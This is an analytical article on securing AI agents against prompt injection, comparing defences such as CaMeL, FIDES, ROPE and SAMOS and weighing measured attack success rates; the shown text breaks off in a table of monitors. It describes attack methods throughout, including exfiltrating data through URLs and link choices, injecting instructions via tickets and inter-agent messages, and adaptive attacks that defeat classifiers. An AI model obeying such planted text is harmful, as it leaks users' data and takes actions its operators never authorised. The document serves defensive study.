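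Ordinary web browsing is one way an agent can leak data. A web address can contain data, so an agent that requests a page from an attacker's site can deliver a secret in the address itself, even if the page doesn't exist. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a setting that prevents this by limiting ChatGPT to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June.

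The restriction is deterministic, but it considerably limits what users can do. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, lists agent mode and deep research among the disabled features, and search results may be out of date. OpenAI doesn't recommend the mode for everyone. Willison welcomed it but inferred that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attacker.

Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and a user with a personal account can switch it off for a single chat. In company-managed workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI advises against permitting write actions whose results an attacker might see. The public code change in the GitHub demonstration was such an action. Even with Lockdown Mode on, planted text can still reach the model and distort its answers.

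The mode wouldn't protect the retailer's money, because a refund doesn't leak data. But the refund server could have its own destination rule and return money only to the card that paid for the order. A fooled agent might then refund the wrong order, but it couldn't pay an attacker who had never bought anything.

Anthropic chose a narrower restriction for web_fetch, the tool Claude uses to open web pages. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, Claude may not construct addresses itself and can open only those that have already appeared in a user's message, in the output of a tool run by the client, or in an earlier search result or fetched page. The server can check this with ordinary code, and the rule blocks the simple attack in which the model adds private data to an attacker's address.

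The weak point was the last item on that list, links from pages the tool had already fetched. Willison (2025) had hoped for a rule that allowed only addresses from the user's prompts, and he noted in September 2025 that this one also accepted those links. In July 2026, Ayush Paul showed how an attacker could exploit them (Willison, 2026). A malicious page could offer many links, all allowed by the rule, and the agent's choice among them revealed information. One choice among *n* links can convey up to log₂ *n* bits, so a series of choices can spell out a short piece of text. Paul obtained a user's name, home city and employer this way.

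Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by no longer letting the tool follow links from pages it has fetched. This makes research slower, because Claude can't open a report linked from an article unless a search returns the report or the user supplies its address.

Support tickets can also contain links, and the client fetches tickets through its own tools. Anthropic now offers developers an optional setting that makes web_fetch refuse addresses found only in those tools' output. A retailer whose agent reads tickets and browses the web would have to turn this setting on.

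## The case for tracking where data came from

Anthropic's rule for web_fetch accepts or refuses an address according to where Claude found it. Supporters of data-flow rules want to check the arguments of every important call this way. A request to refund $80 on order 5512 looks the same whether the support employee chose the order or the agent took it from a stranger's ticket, so checking the request alone can't distinguish the two cases. Software has to record who could have influenced each value when the agent reads it, and keep that record attached to the value until the agent uses it in a call.

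Security researchers call this information-flow control, and it dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that banks, hospitals and other critical users need the firm guarantees this method can give. If the data labels and the policy are correct, ordinary code can refuse a payment chosen by a stranger, however persuasive the stranger's text.

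### Labels and how they combine

The simplest scheme labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted, and as public or secret. A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and secret if any of them is secret. If a stranger's ticket is untrusted and the retailer's refund policy is trusted, a summary of both is therefore untrusted. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the input shaped a language model's answer, so the software labels the answer as if it were computed from everything the model read.

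Labels can also name people. A trust label then lists everyone who could have influenced the value, and a confidentiality label lists everyone who may read it. For a value z computed from x and y:

```
writers(z) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)
readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
```

If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text based on both.

A rule for sending a message can use both kinds of label. This version follows the one in Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a later paper from the same Microsoft group:

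```
allow send(recipients, body) if
    every recipient is in readers(body)
    or the decision to send and the choice of recipients are both trusted
```

Under the first condition, a fooled agent can still send a message that nobody wanted, but only to people who were already entitled to its contents. The second condition lets a user disclose something on purpose, as when the support manager tells the agent to send a report to an outside auditor.

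Suppose a customer, Alice, writes a ticket about order 5512. The agent takes the order number from the ticket and the amount, $80, from the order database. Alice could have influenced the order number, so her name goes on its trust label. Her name also goes on the amount's label because, although the database supplied the $80, she chose which order the agent looked up. She could pick among the amounts on record, but she couldn't invent one.

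Under the strictest refund rule, which requires every argument to be trusted, the agent could almost never pay, because order numbers nearly always come from customers. A more useful rule would use the names to require that any customer who influenced the order number owns the order, and that the amount comes from the database's record of that order. The refund goes through if order 5512 is Alice's and fails if it belongs to another customer, Bob. It also fails if the agent took the amount from the ticket. If the order is Bob's, the message rule also stops the agent from telling Alice what he paid, because only support staff may read both the ticket and Bob's record.

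Here the label replaces the signed token that would otherwise have to name the ticket's customer. Labeling is also more precise than lowering the whole agent's privileges to those of everyone whose text it has read. An agent that handles thirty tickets can keep thirty order numbers, each with its own label. But this works only if no model reads the tickets together, because any answer from a model that has read all thirty is labeled with all thirty names.

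### Fixed workflows

A developer can keep untrusted text from influencing an agent's decisions without labelling where data came from, by fixing the order of the agent's steps in advance. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs and applies them to ten example applications. All six designs require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects.

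The most restrictive design has a model choose from a fixed list of actions and never read the results. A looser one has the model decide on all its tool calls before it reads any tool output. If the user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss, text planted in the calendar can change what the email says but can't add a second recipient. A third design gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and can return only a limited answer, such as yes or no.

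The retailer could use that last design for simple tickets. One model per ticket would return an order number and a reason from a short list, and ordinary code would do the rest. A malicious ticket could falsify only its own order number and reason, but the agent couldn't handle complaints that the developers hadn't planned for. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept this limitation because they think general-purpose agents that depend on current language models are unlikely to give reliable guarantees.

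### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), has a model write a new workflow for each request. Suppose the employee types "refund the order in ticket 812 and email the customer to confirm". CaMeL would turn that into a program something like this:

```
ticket   = read_ticket(812)
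order_id = ask_quarantined_model("Which order is this about?",
                                 ticket, format=int)
order    = look_up_order(order_id)
issue_refund(order_id, order.price)
send_email(ticket.sender, f"We have refunded {order.price}")
```

The work then proceeds as follows:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. It never reads the ticket.
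2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps the results in variables whose contents the planning model doesn't see.
3. Where the program needs a fact from free text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and must answer in the format the program specifies, in this case a whole number.
4. The interpreter labels every variable with its sources and permitted readers, and works out the labels of values computed from others.
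5. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy wouldn't allow by itself.

Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains the flaw that DeepMind researchers found in it. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. Text planted in the notes can't make the quarantined model call a tool, but it can make the model return the attacker's address, and the program will then send the document there. If data carries labels recording where it came from, a policy can block an address that came from an untrusted file.

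Labels also help keep data secret. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal example in which the quarantined model reads private notes and a stranger's email. Text planted in the email makes the model copy the notes into its answer, and the plan sends that answer out. If the interpreter marks an answer as private whenever any of its inputs is private, a check on the outgoing message can stop the leak.

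### What the guarantee covers

Planted text in ticket 812 can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before any model read the ticket. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of the program runs and change values such as the order number. The policies have to handle bad values, so protection against them is only as good as the policies' rules.

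*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a rerun of CaMeL with its policies off. One banking task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, so the planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose any of those tools, even though the program never changed.

The guarantee also assumes that the user's request contains no text from an attacker and that the interpreter tracks labels correctly. If a user pastes an attacker's text into the request, the planning model reads it directly. Garby and colleagues found several gaps in the label tracking. For instance, when a program changes a variable only under a secret condition, the interpreter relabels the variable only if the change happens. An unchanged value also reveals the secret, but it is still labeled public. Inserting an untrusted value into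 a longer piece of text could also cause the interpreter to treat it as trusted. These faults are in one implementation, but they show that code can break a guarantee its design provides. Garby and colleagues also built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs that rule out this class of error.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when one agent gives work to another. Suppose the support agent summarises a ticket and sends a payments agent the message "process this: ..." with the summary inside. The payments agent treats the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model reads the customer's words as instructions. The attack works even if both agents run CaMeL correctly. The researchers' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the labels on the data. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several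 agents. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. All the attacks that succeeded with CaMeL in each agent came through a message between agents.

CaMeL checks calls against its policies one at a time while the program is running, so a long plan can be nearly finished before a policy stops it at the last step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it starts. This check can establish, for example, that an approval always comes before the action that needs it. If the check fails, the planning model receives the path that violates the policy and tries to write a better plan.

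### How many tasks CaMeL completes

The DeepMind researchers reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Later tests found that its guarantee came with a larger loss of completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) adapted the released code and ran it on the original benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 27.5% of tasks on a set of newly generated cases, and that 2.5% of attacks succeeded.

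Policies account for part of the loss. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL, it completed 67% to 71% of the banking tasks with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. Many banking tasks require the agent to act on a file that an outsider could have written, and a strict policy forbids that.

The rest comes from the planning model having to write code to handle a tool's output without having seen any, so somebody has to document the format of every tool's output beforehand. Stronger models handle this better. On AssetOpsBench, a test of industrial maintenance work, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL without policies lowered scores by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. So a good model with well-documented tools and lenient policies may well reach the 77%, but an operator who installs the released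 code and turns on strict policies should expect much less.

Some of the zeros in the security column are also easier to achieve than they look. Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks by whether the plan for the user's task contained the calls that the attack needed. In 97 pairs it didn't, so writing the plan first should defeat the attack even without labels. Only the other 47 pairs test whether the labels and policies work.

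### When labels spread: FIDES

Suppose the employee says only "deal with ticket 812". The right response might be a refund, a replacement or an apology, depending on what the ticket says. CaMeL can handle this if the planning model writes a branch for each possibility in advance. An ordinary agent would read the ticket and decide, but from then on everything it produces would be untrusted, and a strict policy would block all its payments.

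Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, lets the model choose between these approaches as it works. As in an ordinary agent loop, the model picks its next call after each result. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES puts that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool unread or have a quarantined model extract something from it. It can also open the variable, and the conversation then permanently takes on the variable's label.

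FIDES can also account for how much information an answer could carry. If a quarantined model may reply only yes or no, an attacker controls at most one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. A policy could allow a calendar event to be created from such an answer but not from a free-form paragraph drawn from the same email. The retailer could let one of three fixed answers decide between refund, replacement and apology, though an attacker could still cause the wrong one to be chosen.

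Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without this feature. Against an ordinary agent with no policies, 152 attacks succeeded. With policies on, none succeeded against FIDES after the researchers excluded three that the benchmark had counted wrongly. But the labels in this test were unusually favourable, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The defence therefore started with a complete list of the places an attacker could write. A company would have to work out that list itself.

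Averaged over the four settings, the agent completed 84% of ordinary tasks without policies and 42% with them. FIDES completed 50% with policies, so hiding data in variables recovered only 8 of the 42 points lost. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent under the same policies grew from 8 points to 16.

Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons are unfair to systems with labels. A deployed agent without labels usually has to ask the user before every important action, and tests of the undefended agent assume that the user always approves. A system with labels has to ask only when it can't show that a call complies with the policy. They propose reporting the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals. Earlier papers had in effect compared a protected agent at *k* = 0 with an unprotected one at *k* = ∞.

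Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES. It gives the model the policies and the current labels, so the model can avoid opening a variable when that would block a later step. The agent can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which means declaring it trusted. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten calls. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks without approvals than FIDES did, and needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall.

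Fewer questions should help with approval fatigue, but each endorsement is riskier than an approval. A user who skims an email and vouches for it authorises whatever the agent does because of text planted in it. The tests included no attacks and assumed that users would approve correctly, so they don't show how often people would endorse the wrong email.

### Rules for each task: ROPE

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and plan freely. When the agent proposes a call that changes something, ROPE checks whether each sensitive argument, such as a payment's recipient, appears word for word in a source that the task permits. It does this without following values through the model.

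Three kinds of source can count as trusted: the user's own request and identity, messages from an authenticated sender whom the user named, and protected records such as a platform's log of past orders. Before the agent starts, a model called the router reads the request and some facts about the account, but no tool outputs, and sets a rule for each sensitive argument. If the user writes "pay the amount Maria emailed me", the router can allow a value from Maria's authenticated emails. If the user states the amount, it can allow only that amount. As the agent runs, ordinary code labels each tool output by its origin and checks every call against these rules.

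For the refund, the employee might ask the agent to handle Alice's ticket. The router could accept an order number from text that the ticket system attributes to Alice, but require the amount to appear in the retailer's order records. This check would block a demand for $5,000 that appears only in the ticket, but it would also block a legitimate partial refund, because the agent calculates that amount and it appears in no record. Because ROPE checks each value separately, planted text could also lead the agent to combine order 5512 with the price of a more expensive order it had looked up. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may influence which of the accepted values the agent chooses.

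They tested ROPE on the benchmark from *AgentDyn* (2026), whose tasks often require an agent to change its plan as it reads. CaMeL completed none of these tasks. Across four models, ROPE limited attack success to 0.2% to 0.3% and completed up to 84% as many tasks as the undefended agent. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 36.7% of tasks, compared with 46.7% for the undefended agent.

The router accounts for much of this. When the researchers replaced it with a fixed rule that every sensitive value must come from the request, GPT-4o-mini completed only 18.3% of tasks. When they instead accepted any value that existed in the environment, 30.6% of attacks succeeded. The result also depends on using a strong router, here Claude Opus 4.8, because cheaper ones set looser rules and let through up to 5.8% of attacks. An operator can forbid the router to loosen the default rules. This reduced attack success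 to zero for every router tested, but with the cheaper routers the agent completed no more than 18.3% of tasks.

ROPE still can't help when the only source of a value is text that an attacker could have written. In one task, the user asks the agent to fetch an electricity bill from a website and pay it. The account number appears only in the bill, so ROPE refuses the payment, as it would if an attacker had replaced the number. In the tests without attacks, ROPE refused a call in 96 of the tasks that failed, and 83 of these had this problem.

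The agent can't tell from a label whether the bill is genuine. The user could put the account number in the request, or the electricity company could sign its bills. Without either, refusing the payment and asking the user seems right, though the agent then can't do the job alone.

### Who writes the labels: SAMOS

Somebody has to decide what each label should be in all of these systems, and a single tool output may need several. In an order history, the price comes from the retailer's records, but an outside seller may have written the product description. Willison welcomed CaMeL but was nervous about any design that requires users to think about security policies. The DeepMind researchers list the work of writing and maintaining policies among CaMeL's limitations.

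Software can do some of this work. For ROPE, Claude Opus 4.8 read the tools' descriptions and drafted the table of sensitive arguments and default rules, which the researchers then reviewed. This only has to be done once for each set of tools, but an argument missing from the table gets no protection. Labels are harder to apply in other kinds of agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the two-model design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. It leaves out label-based policies and instead restricts how the program may use the quarantined model.

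In *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows*, Ntousakis (2026) reduces the work by labelling tools instead of data. His system, SAMOS, runs in an MCP gateway. The developer or administrator gives each tool two labels, each high or low, one for the confidentiality of what it reads and one for the places it writes to. The gateway keeps a single label for the session, updates it after each call and refuses calls that would break the policy. SAMOS doesn't change the agent or its planning, so a company could add it to clients it already uses.

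Ntousakis demonstrates this on the GitHub attack that Invariant Labs published. The agent reads the public issues, so the session's label becomes low. When the planted text leads the agent to try to open a private repository, which is marked high, the gateway refuses. This is stricter than the message rule, which would let the agent read the private files but not publish them. The gateway would also refuse an owner who wanted to compare a public bug report with private code.

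The demonstration also shows a problem with labelling whole tools. GitHub's file-reading tool opens both public and private repositories, so no single label fits it. Ntousakis suggests changing the tool to report the confidentiality of each file, or splitting it in two. Either way, the people who write the tools would again have to do some of the labelling work. He tested SAMOS only on this case, not on a benchmark, so there is no figure for how many ordinary tasks it would block. Its labels also don't record which customer wrote what, so it couldn't enforce the refund rule.

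### False content that changes no call

Planted text can do harm without changing any tool call. If a user asks for a summary of recent emails, text planted in one of them can make the quarantined model write an empty or misleading summary, even though the plan runs as intended and the right person receives the result.

Of the 51 attacks that succeeded against ROPE in its standard tests, 23 got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its reply. Another 21 put harmful content, such as a phishing link, into a message to someone the user had chosen. In the remaining 7, the user had left a sensitive value to be determined entirely by text that the attacker could write.

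Garby and colleagues also encountered that last problem. Attacks on their agent succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks. Both involved the same request, to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent's plan could endorse data, marking it as trusted, and it had endorsed the file. With endorsement switched off, the system blocked the attack, but it also blocked the task when the file was genuine. They note that CaMeL's original evaluation contained the same case, and they regard it as a limit of information-flow control in general.

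Defenders of labels can fairly answer that a forged bill or a false review would also mislead a human assistant, and that labels still prevent the attacker from using the lie to trigger an unrelated action. For the support agent, the lie is Alice's claim that her parcel was late. Every label on her refund can still be correct, because she owns the order and the amount comes from the database. The retailer can prevent this false refund only by adding the delivery record to the policy, so that the payment depends on the courier's data instead of on what Alice wrote.

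## Whether a low attack success rate is enough

A correct rule in ordinary code blocks certain calls entirely, while a trained model or a classifier can only make them unlikely. Cat Wu of Anthropic said in July 2026 that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" on Claude Code in auto mode. She added that the risk from prompt injection and exfiltration was far lower than with an average human reviewer. On this view, an agent that almost never fails is safe enough, because the person who would otherwise do the job also makes mistakes.

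Security engineers usually want more than a low attack success rate. An attacker can choose the wording and keep changing it until something works, so engineers judge a restriction by how well it withstands repeated attempts. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) thinks nobody can prevent prompt injection in the general case, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The retailer needs to know whether those cases include the new attacks a determined attacker would write.

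### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the stricter view. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all sell models that need such defences.

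Some of the 12 defences were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks. They relied on written prompts, training, a separate detector or a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. For each defence, the researchers followed the original test procedure where they could and chose the attack method they thought most likely to work. Their automated methods proposed a text, scored the system's response and used the score to improve the next attempt.

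They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges set in AgentDojo. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it processed their text, so they got far more feedback than entrants in Irarrázaval's email challenge.

Three of the defences already described did badly against adaptive attacks. Spotlighting's attack success rate was as low as 1% against AgentDojo's fixed attacks but above 95% against the adaptive one. Meta SecAlign's rose from 2% to 96%, and the attack on StruQ succeeded in every case tested. Of four detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71%. On a selected subset of the challenges, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded on all of them. A developer who had run only the automated search would have overestimated those defences.

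The attackers worked under conditions that favoured them. After each attempt, the automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score, which the writer of a support ticket would never see. Nasr and colleagues also assumed a large computing budget, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort it took. That effort matters to a retailer, which may never attract an attacker with a cluster of GPUs. The researchers concede that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks.

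All 12 defences depend on how a model behaves, so the study is not evidence against a $500 limit enforced by the refund server. The study also predates the current models.

### The Trajectory Labs evaluation

The best evidence for the other view is an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. It covered 72 scenarios in which planted text was meant to cause irreversible harm, such as exfiltration, financial fraud or the theft of login details. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic and ran each one ten times per configuration, for a total of 720 attempts per configuration.

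| Model | Client and mode | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Claude Code, auto mode | 0% for each |
| The same three models | Claude Code, permission checks bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

An average of 0.09% over three models corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. The difference between 2 and 0 is too small to show that auto mode helped, so the models themselves seem to have resisted nearly all the attacks. A different test gives better evidence for the extra checks. In Anthropic's safety report on Opus 5, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. Without safeguards, they succeeded in 11 scenarios when the model reasoned before acting and 15 when it didn't, compared with none when auto mode was on.

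Trajectory Labs didn't adapt its attacks to the models in the table, which is the main gap in its evaluation. It tuned them on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then ran them against the newer ones. In Gray Swan's own competition, attacks that broke weaker models "barely transferred upward" to stronger ones. The zero success rate may therefore be partly due to outdated attacks. This doesn't easily explain why GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, since attacks tuned on a Claude model should, if anything, work better against later Claude models than against a GPT model.

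The evaluation also left out the safeguards in each company's own browser extension, because Trajectory Labs built a single browser connection for both clients. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at its maximum reasoning effort and the Claude models at high effort. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the result. The published figures don't include how many ordinary tasks the agents completed.

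Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, says the attack that Rehberger reported later in August got past auto mode in 10 of 15 runs, a small sample spread over three set-ups. Rehberger's method wasn't among the 72 scenarios, so both results can be correct. Crosley reports that Anthropic closed Rehberger's report, explaining that auto mode uses a best-effort classifier and is not a security guarantee. The company named operating-system isolation and limits on network traffic as the real boundary. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, agrees with Rehberger that only a sandbox is safe for anyone who might attract a deliberate attack. Anthropic's formal position is therefore closer to its critics' than Wu's remark suggests.

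### What a zero can establish

The calculation for the 6,000 emails in Irarrázaval's challenge works for any test with no successes. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of succeeding, the upper limit at 95% confidence is the rate at which *n* attempts have only a 5% chance of all failing:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,  so  p ≈ 3 / n

n = 720:  p ≈ 0.4%
n = 72:   p ≈ 4%
```

The first limit depends on all 720 attempts being independent, but the ten runs of each scenario use the same planted text. If each scenario's ten runs count as one trial, the evaluation has 72 trials and the limit is ten times as high.

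Anthropic's report on Opus 5 gives some idea of which limit is closer. In a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, attackers had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 0.54% of attempts succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800. All 2,600 attempts in 13 of the scenarios failed, so the success rate in the remaining one was about 7.5%.

The coding test shows the same pattern less strongly. With a probe scanning tool outputs, 0.18% of attempts succeeded, and the successes were all in 4 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had an equal chance of success, about 12 scenarios would have had at least one. So a model's failures cluster in a few scenarios, and a developer learns more from testing new scenarios than from repeating the same ones. Repeats are still useful, because ten runs of a scenario with a 7.5% attack success rate would miss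 the weakness 46% of the time, compared with 92.5% for a single run.

This clustering also affects how the Opus 5 results compare with the 2025 study. Nasr and colleagues mostly measured whether a long search eventually found a text that worked. The closest figure for Opus 5 in the coding test is the share of scenarios broken, 13 of 40 without the probe, not the 0.56% of attempts that succeeded. The attacker in that test had trained on earlier models, so one that adapted to Opus 5 might have broken more scenarios.

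A large collection of attacks can also lack variety. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a November study that used two automated attackers to produce training data for a small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The model trained on the larger collection did worse against new attacks, which succeeded on as many as 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The researchers think the larger collection was mostly rewordings of a few ideas. The 40 tasks were known weak spots, and the pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups tested.

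The 0.4% and 4% limits apply only to attacks like those in the test, not to methods the testers didn't think of.

### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, that chance is about 10% over 100 attempts and 63% over 1,000.

Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula for independent attempts overstates how fast the risk grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for that model, now a year old, from a Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. The success rate was 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred, compared with the 38% and 99% expected if attempts were independent. Some targets withstood many more attempts than the average suggests,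 but the success rate kept rising.

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the system and risks detection with each attempt. This is a fair point about the refund agent, since a customer who sends 200 strange tickets will probably draw attention, and the retailer can limit how many tickets an account may open.

This argument is less convincing when the attacker doesn't care which agent is fooled. According to the same report, one text on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads it. If 1,000 companies each have an agent that reads the page once, each company sees at most one attempt. Wu's comparison with human reviewers is also weaker here, because thousands of agents run on the same model. A forged email that fools one employee may not fool the next, but a text that works on one of these agents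 has a good chance of working on the others until the developer changes the model.

The model that reads the text may not be the one the operator chose. In some of Anthropic's products, a classifier can pass a request meant for Claude Fable 5.1 to the older Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 was much easier to attack than Opus 5 in the coding, computer and browser tests. Anthropic's injection tests of Fable 5.1 account for this fallback, and an operator's own tests should too.

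### Rates for current models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, the newest comparison, covers the models that companies were deploying in November 2026. It adds attacks based on the firm's own research to long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Over five attempts, attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. The margins of error are about 2 to 4 percentage points, so the test can't reliably separate Astra from Fable 5.2. PromptArmor sells security services and promotes the benchmark on how often its attacks succeed, so unlike a model developer, it has an incentive to report high success rates.

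Two slightly older models appear in several of these tests:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark, 1 attempt | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| Gray Swan benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% | 20.0% |
| Trajectory Labs, with the client's reviewing classifier | 0% | 5.83% |
| FrontierBreach, 5 attempts | 10.0% | 33.3% |

Opus 5 resists attacks better than the other models in every test, but its attack success rate ranges from zero to 10% depending on the attacks, the tasks and the safeguards. None of these tests closely resembles the retailer's tickets, so an operator calculating risk should use a range that wide, at least until somebody tests the actual system.

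### Which uses can bear the risk

Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 malicious tickets in a year. At a success rate of 0.1%, the retailer should expect one wrongful refund. The refund server enforces the $500 limit, so that refund costs at most $500, and a shop that already tolerates some returns fraud can absorb the loss. At 4%, the upper limit from the 72 scenarios, the retailer should expect 40 wrongful refunds, costing up to $20,000. That loss would be unpleasant but survivable, and a limit on total refunds per day would help the retailer notice it early.

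A low attack success rate is enough where other software limits the damage from each successful attack and the operator will notice repeated ones. The limit matters more than the exact rate, because an attacker who finds an injection that works will reuse it. An agent that summarises public web pages or drafts replies for an employee to send can meet this standard, as long as it has no access to secrets.

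A low attack success rate is not enough for an agent that can read every customer's records, use the company's payment credentials or delete a production database. The first successful attack may cost more than the agent will ever save, so neither a 63% nor a 10% chance of one is acceptable. The operator needs a restriction that holds whatever the model does, or has to withhold these powers. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which is sensible but weak protection, because the testers it hired refused few dangerous commands.

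### A test that could settle it

After the Trajectory Labs results, Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. A convincing test would need both skilled people and automated search, since people found weaknesses that the search missed. The attackers would need to know how the defence works and be able to adapt their attacks to the exact model and client on sale. Neither the developer nor a security vendor should control which results are published.

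The test would also need many more distinct scenarios. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that attackers can break fewer than one scenario in 1,000, they would have to fail in about 3,000 different ones. The report should give the share of scenarios broken after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts, along with the share of ordinary tasks completed. If the share of scenarios broken levels off near zero, repeated attempts help the attacker little, and the case for relying on a low rate becomes much stronger. If it keeps climbing, as it did for Opus 4.5, a low rate on a single attempt mostly measures how long an attack takes to succeed.

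Even an attack success rate of zero would cover only the attackers who took part and the effort they made. Nasr and colleagues point out that failing to break a defence can't prove it robust. Anthropic has run live bug bounties in which participants attack its latest model directly, and it was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published that model's safety report.

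## Whether a policy can stop the attacker's calls without stopping the user's

An operator who can't accept even one successful attack needs code that refuses harmful calls whatever the model does. How well that code works depends on its policy, which can allow a call that helps the attacker but breaks no rule, or block a call that the user wanted.

The $500 refund rule can allow an attacker's call and block a legitimate one. If an attacker plants text in a ticket that leads the agent to refund $450 on the attacker's own order, the rule allows it, because the caller and arguments that AWS's gateway checks are the same whoever prompted the refund. The rule also blocks the full refund owed to a customer whose $620 washing machine arrived broken.

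A policy can separate the attacker's calls from the user's only if the two kinds of call differ in some fact that code can check. Lowering the limit to $100 would stop the planted request, but it would also block every genuine refund between $100 and $500. Changing the limit can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. A rule that also checks the courier's record could reduce both, because that record differs between honest and dishonest claims.

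### Four monitors and 33 attack variants

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, measured the benefit of stricter checks. They built a simulated workplace with 12 tools. Five read data such as emails and files, and seven take actions such as sending email or changing a setting on industrial equipment. In each of 13 tasks, the agent reads something that contains a planted instruction. A program independent of the defence under test checked whether each executed call went beyond what the user's request authorised.

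The researchers compared four monitors, all written in ordinary code, and counted how many of 33 working attack variants each would admit:

| Monitor | What it checks | Variants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Tool allow-list | The tool's name | 27 |
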